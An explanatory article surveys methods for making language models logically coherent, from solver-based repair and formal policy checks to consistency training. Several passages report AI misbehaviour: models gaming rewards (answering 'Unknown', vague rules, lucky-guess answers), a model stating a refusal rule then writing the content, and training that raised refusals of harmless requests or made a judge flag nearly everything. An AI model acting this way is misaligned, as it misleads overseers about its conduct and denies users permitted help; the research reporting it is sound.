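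In a test on 12,636 simple facts, such as whether a lion can drink liquids, ConCoRD raised the consistency of the smaller of two question-answering models from 83.5% to 92.0%. Consistency here is the share of relevant implications that the answers respected. The F1 score, which measures how accurately the model picks out the true statements, rose from 0.831 to 0.914. With the benchmark's handwritten rules instead of the estimated links, consistency rose further, to 93.4%, but the F1 score was only 0.862. This may be because handwritten rules such as "all mammals have fur" have exceptions, and a solver that enforces them will turn some correct answers into errors.

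*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system in which the model supplies the rules itself. For each option in a multiple-choice question, REFLEX prompts the model for reasons the option might be true, then for reasons those reasons might be true, and so on. It adds the negation of every statement, and has the model judge whether each statement is true and whether each conclusion follows from its reasons. The resulting belief graph contains more than 350 statements for an average question. In one example, the model had accepted both "spiders give live birth" and "spiders do not give live birth", and the solver rejected the false one.

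With REFLEX, the share of rules that the model's beliefs satisfied rose from 86–88% to 96–97% on three sets of questions. The solver was trying to satisfy those same rules, which makes the gain less impressive. ConCoRD's improvement is better evidence because the researchers scored it on handwritten rules that the system had not used. REFLEX's accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point on any set. Its reasons came from the same model as the answers, so they may often have shared that model's mistakes.

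Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked an important rule. When asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, the system chose "a lung" over "the liver" because the graph had no rule that people can live with one lung. In another 30% or so, the solver failed to correct a false belief. In one case, the model had correctly answered that river deltas do not always provide fresh water, but it assigned high confidence to the claims that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. The solver therefore changed the correct answer to fit the two false ones, as in the second warfarin case.

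ConCoRD can also miss contradictions because it compares statements only in pairs. "The patient takes warfarin or heparin", "the patient does not take warfarin" and "the patient does not take heparin" cannot all be true, but any two of them can. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) introduces QXR, a system that looks for conflicts among any number of claims. It asks a language model whether a whole set of claims is consistent. If not, it asks about smaller parts of the set until it isolates a group of claims that conflict but would be consistent if any one were removed. It then deletes as few claims as it can to resolve the conflicts, and checks again.

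Models that tried to do all this in one step often deleted too many claims. On sets of about 28 claims with two to six contradictions, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept, compared with 97% when it used QXR. On a second dataset, whose contradictions were mostly more obvious, it did slightly better without QXR (98% against 96%). Deleting either half of a contradictory pair earns full credit, so these scores measure how much a repair preserves, not whether the remaining claims are true. He and colleagues warn that automatic deletion can suppress valid minority evidence.

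### Choosing which side of an argument to accept

Coherence-driven inference, a method from cognitive science, makes the problem of choosing between conflicting claims explicit. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, has a language model extract the main claims from an argument and rate related pairs from −1 (inconsistent) to 1 (consistent). An optimiser then splits the claims into two groups, $U$ and the rest, so as to maximise

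$$-\sum_{u\in U,\,v\notin U}A_{uv}$$

where $A_{uv}$ is the rating of claims $u$ and $v$. Suppose the claims are "takes warfarin", "takes an anticoagulant" and "takes no drugs that slow clotting". The first two get a rating of 1 with each other and −1 with the third. Separating the third claim from the others scores 2, and every other split scores 0.

The formula gives the same score whichever group we accept, so we need a fact from outside the argument to choose between them. Huntsman applied the method to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools. The split fell between the doctrine of "separate but equal" and the evidence that segregation did harm. A well-known psychological experiment with dolls had demonstrated that harm, which is a reason to accept the second group. Other arguments have no such fact, so a person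 has to choose which group to accept.

One of these is the Melian Dialogue, an ancient debate between Athens and a small island it later conquered. The optimiser grouped one of the islanders' claims, that Athenian aggression would create more enemies, with the Athenians' claims. Huntsman sees this as significant because Athens later lost the war. It could also be a misclassification, and the coherence score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

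### Adjusting probabilities

A system that works with probabilities can adjust each one slightly instead of reversing an answer. Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric measures the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model. Calculating it also produces a coherent set of prices, which they used to build a system called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, the system writes the related questions needed for a coherence check, gets a forecast for each, calculates the coherent prices and returns the one for the original question.

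Suppose the underlying model gives 0.8 to P and 0.6 to not-P. The system adjusts these to coherent probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38, and answers 0.62. If P turns out to be true, the squared error on P has risen from 0.04 to 0.14, while the error on not-P has fallen from 0.36 to 0.14. The total error is lower, but the user asked only about P and got a worse answer. The theorem that incoherent probabilities can always be improved therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will be more accurate, because the theorem applies to the whole set of forecasts and the system returns only one.

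The corrected forecasts can still be incoherent. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the original question, the system combines 0.5 and 0.6 and answers 0.55. For the first paraphrase, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and answers 0.65, so the two answers still differ by 0.1.

Their solution is to run the system on its own output. At depth 2, it corrects forecasts that it has already corrected once, so the original question now gets about 0.60. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the forecasts converge to values other than 0 or 1 as the depth increases, the violations shrink to zero. But covering all ten of their checks takes 49 model calls per question at depth 1 and $49^r$ at depth $r$, because each call becomes 49 calls at the next level. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, they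 estimated that this would cost about $0.02 per question at depth 1 and $2,500 at depth 4.

They therefore tested the system on only one or two checks at a time. The table shows results on questions from news articles:

| System | Negation violations | Conjunction violations | Average arbitrage profit, ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 43% | 20% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
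| Negation, depth 1 | 33% | 45% | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, depth 4 | 9% | 65% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, depth 4 | 44% | 12% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase, depth 4 | 6% | 39% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence, applied four times | 53% | 5% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation at depth 4 worked well on negation itself. Among the other nine checks, violations fell on four and rose on five. Conjunction violations more than tripled, the average profit over all ten checks rose by half, and the forecasts became less accurate. A likely cause is that the model forecasts negated questions less well, as GPT-5.1 did in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, so mixing in those forecasts would make the original ones worse.

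Paraphrase and expected evidence gave better results, with lower Brier scores and smaller violations overall. But both methods combine several forecasts of the same event, which tends to cancel out noise and could by itself explain part of the improvement. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing the expected evidence version with a model that simply thinks about the related questions before it answers. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from enforcing a rule of probability.

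### Checking answers against written rules

A hospital or company often has written rules that answers must respect. A system can translate both the rules and the answer into formal logic and have a solver compare them. Suppose a hospital's policy is that patients on an anticoagulant may have ibuprofen only if a consultant approves, and that all other patients may have it. Write A for "Ann is on an anticoagulant", M for "Ann may have ibuprofen" and C for "a consultant has approved". The policy becomes two formulas:

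$$A\wedge M\rightarrow C\qquad\qquad \neg A\rightarrow M$$

A chatbot tells a nurse that Ann may have ibuprofen. The solver adds the known facts about Ann to the rules and runs two tests, one with the chatbot's answer added and one with its negation:

| Can the answer be true? | Can its negation be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | accept |
| no | yes | reject |
| yes | yes | cannot tell |
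| no | no | the rules and facts contradict each other |

If Ann takes warfarin and no consultant has approved, the solver rejects the answer. If the record doesn't mention approval, the solver can't determine whether to reject it, because the rules allow both possibilities. The system can then withhold the answer or ask for the missing fact.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used this approach to keep a series of answers consistent. Their benchmark has 390 case files on topics such as scheduling, access rights and diagnosis, each with several related questions. The model labels each statement as entailed by the file, contradicted by it, or unknown. After each answer, the solver checks whether all the answers so far can be true together with the file. If they can't, the solver identifies a group of conflicting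 answers, and the model gets up to two attempts to revise them. If both attempts fail, the latest answer is changed to "unknown".

These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Answers correct | Consistent sets of answers | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 answers | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
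| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Majority voting gave the most accurate answers but left contradictions in more than a third of the sets because it treats each question separately. The solver with repair removed most contradictions and was about as accurate as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

The 94% should be treated with some caution, because consistency is measured by whether a solver finds the translated answers compatible, which is what the system enforces. A model that always answered "unknown" would score 100%, since that answer commits the model to nothing. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers rose by no more than about one percentage point. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the version without repair, which replaces conflicting answers with "unknown" and, by their figures, fixed more than one answer in an average set of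 about five.

The solver's result also depends on an accurate translation. In the ibuprofen policy, a language model could misread "only if a consultant approves" as "if a consultant approves" and write $A\wedge C\rightarrow M$. Nothing would then forbid ibuprofen without approval, so the solver would answer "cannot tell" where it should reject. A solver can detect faulty syntax, but not a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

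Salla and colleagues report that their translations were 91% to 95% accurate, depending on the subject. They describe a sample of 25 cases per subject but give results out of 40, so the counts behind these figures are inconsistent. If about 93% of individual answers were translated correctly and the errors were independent, all five answers in a set would be correct only about 70% of the time. The researchers say every error they found led to a cautious "unknown", but eight errors are too few to show that this always happens.

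Amazon sells a tool of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, through its cloud service. A language model drafts formal rules from a company's document, the company's staff review and test them, and the tool checks a chatbot's answers against the rules. Amazon advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy when it made the tool generally available in August 2025. That is Amazon's own best-case figure, and accuracy could be lower for a company with an ambiguous policy.

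Even with a perfect translation, an answer can be false, because the solver proves only that it follows from the formal rules and facts it received. Suppose Ann takes warfarin but her record wrongly says that she takes no anticoagulant. The policy allows ibuprofen for any patient who takes no anticoagulant, so the solver would correctly prove that Ann may have it, and she could bleed as a result. The proof would be just as valid if the hospital had written a bad policy. A user who sees "verified" next to such an answer may trust it more than the chatbot's answer alone.

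### The limits of exact enforcement

Deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true is called the satisfiability problem. With $n$ yes-or-no statements, there are $2^n$ combinations of answers. In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook showed that the problem is what is now called NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given combination works, but no known method finds a working one quickly in every case. Repairing an inconsistent set by deleting as few statements as possible is at least as hard.

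Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that deciding whether a set of probabilities for logical statements is coherent is also NP-complete. A coherent forecast divides a total of 1 among as many as $2^n$ cases, but if any such division matches $n$ stated probabilities, so does one that uses at most $n+1$ cases. A computer can verify that smaller division quickly, which is why the problem is no harder than NP-complete.

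These results describe the worst case, and many practical sets of rules are much easier. Twenty yes-or-no statements have about a million combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. A large set is also manageable if it splits into separate parts. Suppose a hospital has ten statements about each of 50 patients, and no rule connects one patient with another. A solver can check 1,024 combinations for each patient, or 51,200 in all, instead of $2^{500}$.

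Exact repair can still be feasible when the parts of the problem are loosely connected. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan show that once the conflicts are known, the repair time grows as $2^{t+1}$ multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem, where $t$ is the treewidth, a measure of how densely the conflicts connect the claims. If each claim conflicts only with its neighbours in a chain, $t$ is 1 however long the chain is. Such loose connections help explain how solvers can handle belief graphs with hundreds of statements.

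The same is true of coherence-driven inference. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, point out that finding the best split is equivalent to MAX-CUT, a famously hard problem, but a computer could always find the exact answer for graphs of the size they studied. Their main question was whether a language model could build the right graph.

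Some fixed procedures need no search. For example, a program can apply the published rules for rating clinical trials to the model's answers, so the ratings cannot contradict those answers, though the answers can still be wrong.

A harder problem is that nobody can list all the relevant questions. Every answer has an unlimited number of consequences, and a solver checks only those that a person or a model has supplied. In a hospital, for example, the fact that a patient takes warfarin affects advice about surgery, diet, pregnancy, other drugs and what to do after a fall. A system that checks the first four could still give a contradictory answer about falls. More computing power would let a solver handle more rules, but it wouldn't identify the missing ones.

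Questions also arrive one at a time, and a later answer may show that an earlier one was wrong. The easiest way to restore consistency might then be to withdraw an answer that a surgeon has already acted on. Salla and colleagues tested a version that could revise only the latest answer. Averaged over five models, 89% of its sets of answers were consistent, compared with 91% when the system could also withdraw earlier answers. The restriction lowered consistency only slightly, but it can force a correct new answer to agree with an old mistake. It may then be better to leave the contradiction visible and refer the matter to a person.

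### Logical induction

No reasoner with limited time can be perfectly coherent. For example, the basic rules of arithmetic determine whether the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of pi is a 7, so a fully coherent reasoner that accepts those rules must give this claim a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who cannot calculate the digit would sensibly say 10%.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard that allows for this. In its imagined market, the reasoner sets a price for every mathematical statement each day, while a program gradually proves more of them. De Finetti's standard requires that no trader can ever guarantee a profit, whereas logical induction requires only that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking a limited amount of money. A trader may therefore exploit an inconsistency for a while, but the prices must eventually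 adjust.

Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that meets this standard. They proved that its probabilities converge over time to coherent ones. The probabilities can still be incoherent on any particular day, and there is no general guarantee of how soon a given inconsistency will disappear. The algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice, because it has to consider an ever-growing list of trading strategies.

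## Can training make a model more coherent?

Software that repairs a model's answers must run every time someone asks a question, and it can fix contradictions only between the answers it has. Training could avoid both limits by making the answers agree in the first place. Consistency training is any training that rewards agreement between a model's outputs, or internal states, on related inputs. In experiments so far, it has sharply reduced the contradictions it targeted, but other kinds have often remained or become more common.

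### What ordinary training leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model a question with a good answer and raises the probability of that answer. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods score each answer separately, so neither directly rewards coherence, as Pres and colleagues argue.

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "yes" to the true statement that a patient takes warfarin and "no" to its negation. The usual loss for each question is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to the statement and 0.3 to its negation has a total loss of $-\log(0.9\times0.7)$, or 0.46. A model that assigns them 0.794 and 0.206 has the same loss, although only the second model's probabilities are coherent.

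Training a model on single answers could still make it coherent eventually, because a model that was right about everything would never contradict itself. Pres and colleagues accept this, but this approach requires training data that covers the relevant questions well, and they think developers have nearly used up the easily obtained text.

Dragonevskiy describes a problem that more data would not solve. Suppose half of the writers in the training text believe a claim and half deny it, and the believers write 70% of the formal texts but only 30% of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal, so its two probabilities for the same claim conflict. Dragonevskiy argues that style does not justify the difference, because it is evidence about who wrote a text, while a user's choice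 of wording is not evidence about whether the claim is true. The proof concerns a model trained only to predict text, so later fine-tuning may reduce the problem.

### Three ways to train for coherence

Pres and colleagues give each set of related answers a score $\phi$, which is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. They describe three ways to use it. A hard constraint considers only models that never contradict themselves and picks the one that does best on the ordinary objective, though it is hard to see how to search for such models among networks with billions of parameters. A penalty is more practical. It adds the average score to the ordinary objective $\mathcal{L}$, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for coherence:

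$$\max_\theta\ \big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\big]$$

The remaining method is projection, which finds the consistent distribution of answers closest to the model's own and trains the model towards it. Akyürek and colleagues introduced an early method of roughly this kind, deductive closure training, in 2024. The model writes statements that follow from or conflict with a starting text, selects a set of them that are likely to be true together, and is trained on that set. Pres and colleagues compare deductive closure training to a single round of projection.

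All three methods keep the ordinary training objective because coherence alone is too easy to achieve. For example, a model that gives every question the same answer never fails a paraphrase check.

### Semantic loss

Semantic loss is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model's answers satisfy a rule. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used it to fine-tune models that they call LoCo-LMs. Let A be "the patient takes warfarin" and B "the patient takes an anticoagulant", and let the model give them probabilities $p$ and $q$. As in the ProbCT tests of token probabilities, treating the two answers as independent gives the rule that A implies B a probability of $1-p(1-q)$, so the loss is

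$$-\log\big(1-p(1-q)\big)$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.6, the rule holds with probability $1-0.9\times0.4=0.64$, and the loss is 0.45. The model can reduce this loss by becoming more confident in B, but doubting A works just as well:

| | A | B | Rule holds | Loss | Loss if A is anchored as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| More confident in B | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
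| Doubts A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 2.81 |

Whether training mostly lowers A or raises B depends on the model's starting probabilities. If training could adjust the log-odds of each answer separately, the push to lower A and the push to raise B would be in the ratio $1-p$ to $q$. Here that is 0.1 to 0.6, so B would move more. If the model gave A 0.6 and B 0.05, the ratio would be 0.4 to 0.05, and training would mainly teach the model that the patient doesn't take warfarin. Solvers make the same mistake of changing the right answer when the model is more confident in the wrong one.

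A factual anchor prevents this. If the developer knows that A is true, the rule becomes "A is true, and A implies B", which holds with probability $pq$. Doubting A then raises the loss to 2.81, as the last column shows. The anchored loss resembles ordinary training, since it trains the model to say yes to both A and B. The developer can infer B from A and the implication instead of looking it up.

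The unanchored loss is closely related to projection. Under the original probabilities, the forbidden combination of yes to A and no to B has a probability of 0.36. The nearest distribution that excludes it, by the distance measure that Pres and colleagues use, assigns this combination zero probability and scales up the other three. That raises B from 0.6 to 0.94 and lowers A from 0.9 to 0.84. The distance between the two distributions is $-\log 0.64$, which equals the semantic loss.

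Semantic loss pushes a model towards certainty, which matters wherever people use its probabilities. The loss is zero only if A has a probability of 0 or B has a probability of 1. A model that is unsure of both statements and gives each a probability of 0.5 is coherent but has a loss of 0.29. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independence can also bias what the model learns. The method is therefore better suited to yes-or-no answers than to estimates of risk.

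A rule that involves many statements can allow a huge number of combinations, and adding up their probabilities one by one would take too long. Calanzone and colleagues use a compiler that turns each rule into a circuit, a compact arrangement of additions and multiplications that gives the exact total. Suppose warfarin and heparin each imply "takes an anticoagulant", and the three statements have probabilities $w$, $h$ and $c$. The rule allows five of the eight combinations. In four of them the patient takes an anticoagulant, so the other two answers can be anything, and in the fifth all three answers are no. The circuit needs only two terms:

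$$c+(1-c)(1-w)(1-h)$$

Ten drugs would give 1,025 allowed combinations but still only two terms. Compiling a rule and calculating its loss took 2.5 milliseconds in the experiments. Some rules have no small circuit, so the general problem remains computationally hard.

### What the LoCo-LMs learned

Calanzone and colleagues trained on 1,072 facts about seven entities, such as whether an albatross is a bird, together with general rules that link such facts. They tested the models on the same 12,636 facts as ConCoRD, the system that repairs answers with a solver. They also used the same question-answering model, which has 770 million parameters:

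| Method | Accuracy on facts (F1) | Implications respected |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.81 | 83% |
| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, limited facts | 0.03 | 72% |
| Semantic loss, limited facts | 0.96 | 99% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 75% of all training facts | 0.97 | 98% |
| Semantic loss, 75% of all training facts | 0.95 | 98% |

The 0.03 is a weak baseline because about 90% of the facts were false, so the fine-tuned model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. With more facts, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as semantic loss. Semantic loss seems to have the advantage when few answers are known, because it makes good use of rules. This could help a hospital that has detailed drug guidelines but few labelled cases.

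A second experiment, with Llama 2, tested whether training on one kind of rule helps with others. The last three columns show how often each model's answers passed a check, averaged over four prompt formats:

| Model and training | Facts (F1) | Implication | Contraposition | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 0.27 | 45% | 48% | 34% |
| 7B, none, step-by-step prompt | 0.52 | 64% | 67% | 40% |
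| 70B, none | 0.47 | 31% | 91% | 13% |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 76% | 30% | 10% |
| 7B, semantic loss on negation | 0.22 | 14% | 68% | 48% |
| 7B, semantic loss on implication | 0.98 | 99% | 52% | 1% |
| 7B, semantic loss on all rules | 0.75 | 76% | 82% | 82% |

The model trained on implication passed 99% of implication checks but only 1% of negation checks, so it almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. Testing only implication would have made it look nearly perfect. Training on all the rules together gave the best overall coherence. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was more coherent on average than a model ten times its size without this training, but its F1 score was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for the model trained on implication alone.

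The results also depended strongly on the prompt, which the averages don't show. On the training facts, the model trained on negation passed 93% of negation checks when it had to answer "true" or "false", but none when the choices were "right" or "wrong". Training had used two pairs of answer words, and the test used four. The model trained on all the rules varied much less, passing between 80% and 94% with each pair.

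Some of what the models learned carried over to new subjects. Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower ones. Its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and its pass rate on negation checks rose from 26% to 42%, but its pass rate on contraposition checks fell from 84% to 59%. The models trained on animal facts also became more consistent on unseen chains of science statements. This is weaker evidence, because every statement in those chains was true, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored perfectly.

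### Betting against the model during training

A bettor's guaranteed profit from betting against the model's probabilities can also serve as a training penalty. It is zero for any coherent set of probabilities, including 0.5 for a statement and 0.5 for its negation, so unlike semantic loss, it doesn't push the model towards certainty. But this means a model can avoid the penalty by answering 0.5 to everything.

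Dragonevskiy's first training experiment ran into this problem. The bettor could bet only on negation pairs and on differences between the probabilities a model gave the same claim in two question formats. In four runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the bettor's typical profit on negation pairs from 0.331 to 0.003. But half of the runs collapsed, producing either probabilities close to 0.5 or extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but bore little relation to whether the claims were true.

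Dragonevskiy then added an anchor, a Brier score on statements whose truth was known, and did ten runs. The table compares them with ten runs that trained only on known facts:

| | Untrained | Facts only | Facts, anchor and betting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation pairs | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit on transitivity | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
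| Facts correct | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Multi-step questions correct | 73% | 94% | 91% |

The "facts only" column supports the main claim of Pres and colleagues. Training on single facts made the model much more accurate but no more coherent overall, and clearly less coherent on transitivity. Transitivity here concerns comparisons such as the heights of mountains, not preferences. The penalty made the model more coherent with no clear effect on accuracy, since the last two columns differ in accuracy by no more than the variation between runs.

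The improvement on transitivity is encouraging because that check was held out of training. In the earlier experiment, a check on "and" statements showed no improvement beyond noise. The training carried over reasonably well to new wording. In a second model family, a negation phrase absent from training gave a typical profit of 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty.

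To find out what the penalty contributed, Dragonevskiy tried the anchor without the penalty. The profit on negation pairs still fell to 0.118, but the profit across formats was 0.137, no better than with facts alone. So the anchor explains part of the improvement on negation pairs, while the improvement across formats came from the penalty.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the ten runs failed the stability test, one of them narrowly. At 7 billion parameters, one run in four collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Lowering the penalty's weight or strengthening the anchor prevented this in four further runs, but that is too few to be confident that either change works.

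Another experiment replaced the fixed bets with a small network that learned which bets to make. It chose from four sound bets and four decoys that looked similar but could guarantee nothing. By the end of training, it placed 75% of its stake on the sound bets, up from about half. Such a network could eventually find contradictions that nobody thought to list, although a person prepared all eight options in this experiment.

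### Training a judge to apply many rules

AI developers write long lists of rules for their models and use other models to judge whether responses break them. If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the list, a judge's verdict on the whole list should match its verdicts on the individual rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that these verdicts often don't match. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for 10-year-olds and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the full list.

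Liao and colleagues tested six model judges on 500 conversations, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published guidelines. The judges contradicted themselves in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when given two rules, and in 40% to 80% when given all 57. They were nearly always more lenient when given the whole list. Requiring a verdict on each rule first reduced the contradictions for three models but increased them for two.

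The researchers then used reinforcement learning on Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. They had an unchanged copy of the model judge each rule separately, twice, and rewarded the model in training according to how well its verdict on the whole list matched the result. Suppose three rules each received one "yes, violated" and one "no", and the rest received two "no" verdicts. If each rule's verdict is drawn at random from its two, the chance that at least one is a "yes" is $1-0.5^3=0.875$. A verdict of "yes" on the whole list therefore earns 0.875 and "no" earns 0.125. The model also earned smaller rewards for replies that covered every rule and agreed with their own lists, and a penalty kept its verdicts on separate rules close to the original ones.

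On 500 new conversations, the rate of contradictions fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole list but only 3.7% of its verdicts on separate rules, so the changes were mostly in the intended direction. It also used more tokens to reason, about 2,200 per conversation instead of 1,600.

It is less clear that the new verdicts are better. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of rules at random would find at least one violation in 68% of harmless responses, because it has 57 chances to make a mistake. Liao and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts on each rule and showed that random variation wasn't the main problem, but a majority vote would not remove a consistent tendency to be too strict. They also note that lawyers read each rule in light of the others, and that it would be equally valid to train the separate verdicts to match the overall one.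 The same training on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, substantially reduced contradictions, but the model then found a violation in almost every conversation.

Before this, Liao and colleagues had tried supervised fine-tuning on consistent answers. These were hard to collect because the models rarely produced them, and the fine-tuned models did poorly on new conversations. The researchers give no figures or explanation. Perhaps models are most often consistent on easy conversations, so the examples taught them little about hard ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this limitation because it can reward attempts at any conversation.

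Rewriting the rules also helped. An automated system clarified the wording and stated which rules take priority. With the same judge, the rewritten rules changed 18% to 21% of conversations from inconsistent to consistent and 4% from consistent to inconsistent.

### Matching stated rules to behaviour

A model's description of its own rules can contradict its behavior. When asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, Llama-3.1-8B replied that it would not respond to them. When a user then asked for an argument that non-Western thinkers should be ignored, it wrote one. This fails an implication check between a statement and an action, because the stated rule implied that the model would refuse.

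In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a model's stated rules and its behaviour more consistent. They sampled a rule and a response in separate calls and had a judge score how well the two matched. Training on this score could change the rule to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the rule, or both.

Pres and colleagues began with a case that needs no judge. They taught a model to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and to state the bias of half of them. For the other 50, the model could produce realistic flips, but its stated biases were less accurate than guessing the average bias every time. They then rewarded the model for stating biases that fitted its own flips on 40 of those 50 coins. On the remaining ten, the stated biases explained 64% of the variation in the model's flips, up from 24%. A model trained on the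 true biases of the other 90 coins did no better (62%), although ten coins are a small test.

In the main experiment, the model stated rules for handling requests such as those for hate speech, and Google's Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse under those rules. Before training, the model refused 36% of them. After training that changed only the stated rules, it refused 92%, because the rules now described its behaviour more accurately. Training that changed only its behaviour raised the figure to 62%. That training also cut the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

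Behaviour training also shows why the score used in training is not enough to judge coherence. Judges built from the model itself rated its rules and responses as more consistent after training. But Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse a request less accurately when it was shown the model's stated rule than when it was shown no rule. The untrained model's rules also reduced Gemini's accuracy, but by less. Pres and colleagues suggest that the rules were still vague, so the two models interpreted them differently.

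Vague rules were a persistent problem. Without safeguards, models drifted towards ones such as "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour. A model can also be perfectly consistent by saying it refuses everything and then doing so. The researchers therefore asked for specific conditions, penalised needless refusals, and used judges with conflicting ethical views, who were likely to disagree about a vague rule. The training requests also have to test the rules. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that there were few refusals for its rules to explain.

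### Can training for accuracy do the job by itself?

Some models become more coherent without any reward for it. The forecasting model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* learned from about 52,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. It gave an answer and a probability $q$, and the reward was

$$2-(1-q)^2\ \text{ if right},\qquad -q^2\ \text{ if wrong}$$

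Although this reward does not compare forecasts with each other, the trained model's forecasts of events up to 2028 were more coherent, by 44% on the arbitrage metrics and 19% on the frequentist metrics according to the paper's main text. The reductions of 15% and 4% mentioned earlier point in the same direction but are much smaller, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that true probabilities are coherent, so forecasts that move closer to them tend to become more coherent too.

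The model's behavior depended on the exact reward. When the researchers left out the fixed bonus for a right answer and rewarded only well-judged probabilities, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, compared with about 4% when they included the bonus.

Rewarding correct answers can also create contradictions. In *Weather-R1*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about weather maps. When they rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, the model's reasoning ended up supporting a different option from its final answer, or no option, in 33% of responses. The problem grew as training went on. The reward for correctness depended only on the final answer, so the model could earn it with a lucky guess even if its reasoning supported another option.

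Wu and colleagues then added a reward for agreement. A second model read only the reasoning and chose the option it best supported, and the trained model earned the reward if its answer matched that choice. Contradictions fell to 1.8%. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 52.9% on the weather questions and from 79.5% to 86.5% on science questions from another source. The second model also measured the contradiction rate, but its choices matched human labels almost perfectly on a sample of 300 responses. The reward compares reasoning and answer within a single response, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answers to different questions became more coherent.

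A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own cases therefore can't assume that coherence will improve along with accuracy. It should run the same coherence checks before and after training.

### Cost, model size and untrained checks

Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama on one graphics processor. A trained model also needs no solver when it answers. On the animal facts, the smaller model took 2,405 seconds after training, compared with 3,669 for the same model with ConCoRD. The extra reward in *Weather-R1* made each training step only 0.55% longer. The 31-billion-parameter judge needed more computing power, taking 31 hours to train on four high-end processors. The separate verdicts alone required about 470,000 model calls, two for each of 57 rules in 4,115 conversations.

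Semantic loss also requires rules and known facts, which are harder to supply. Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules can damage a model's consistency and fluency. A hospital that finds a mistake in a solver's rules can correct it in minutes, but a mistake trained into a model would be much harder to locate and remove.

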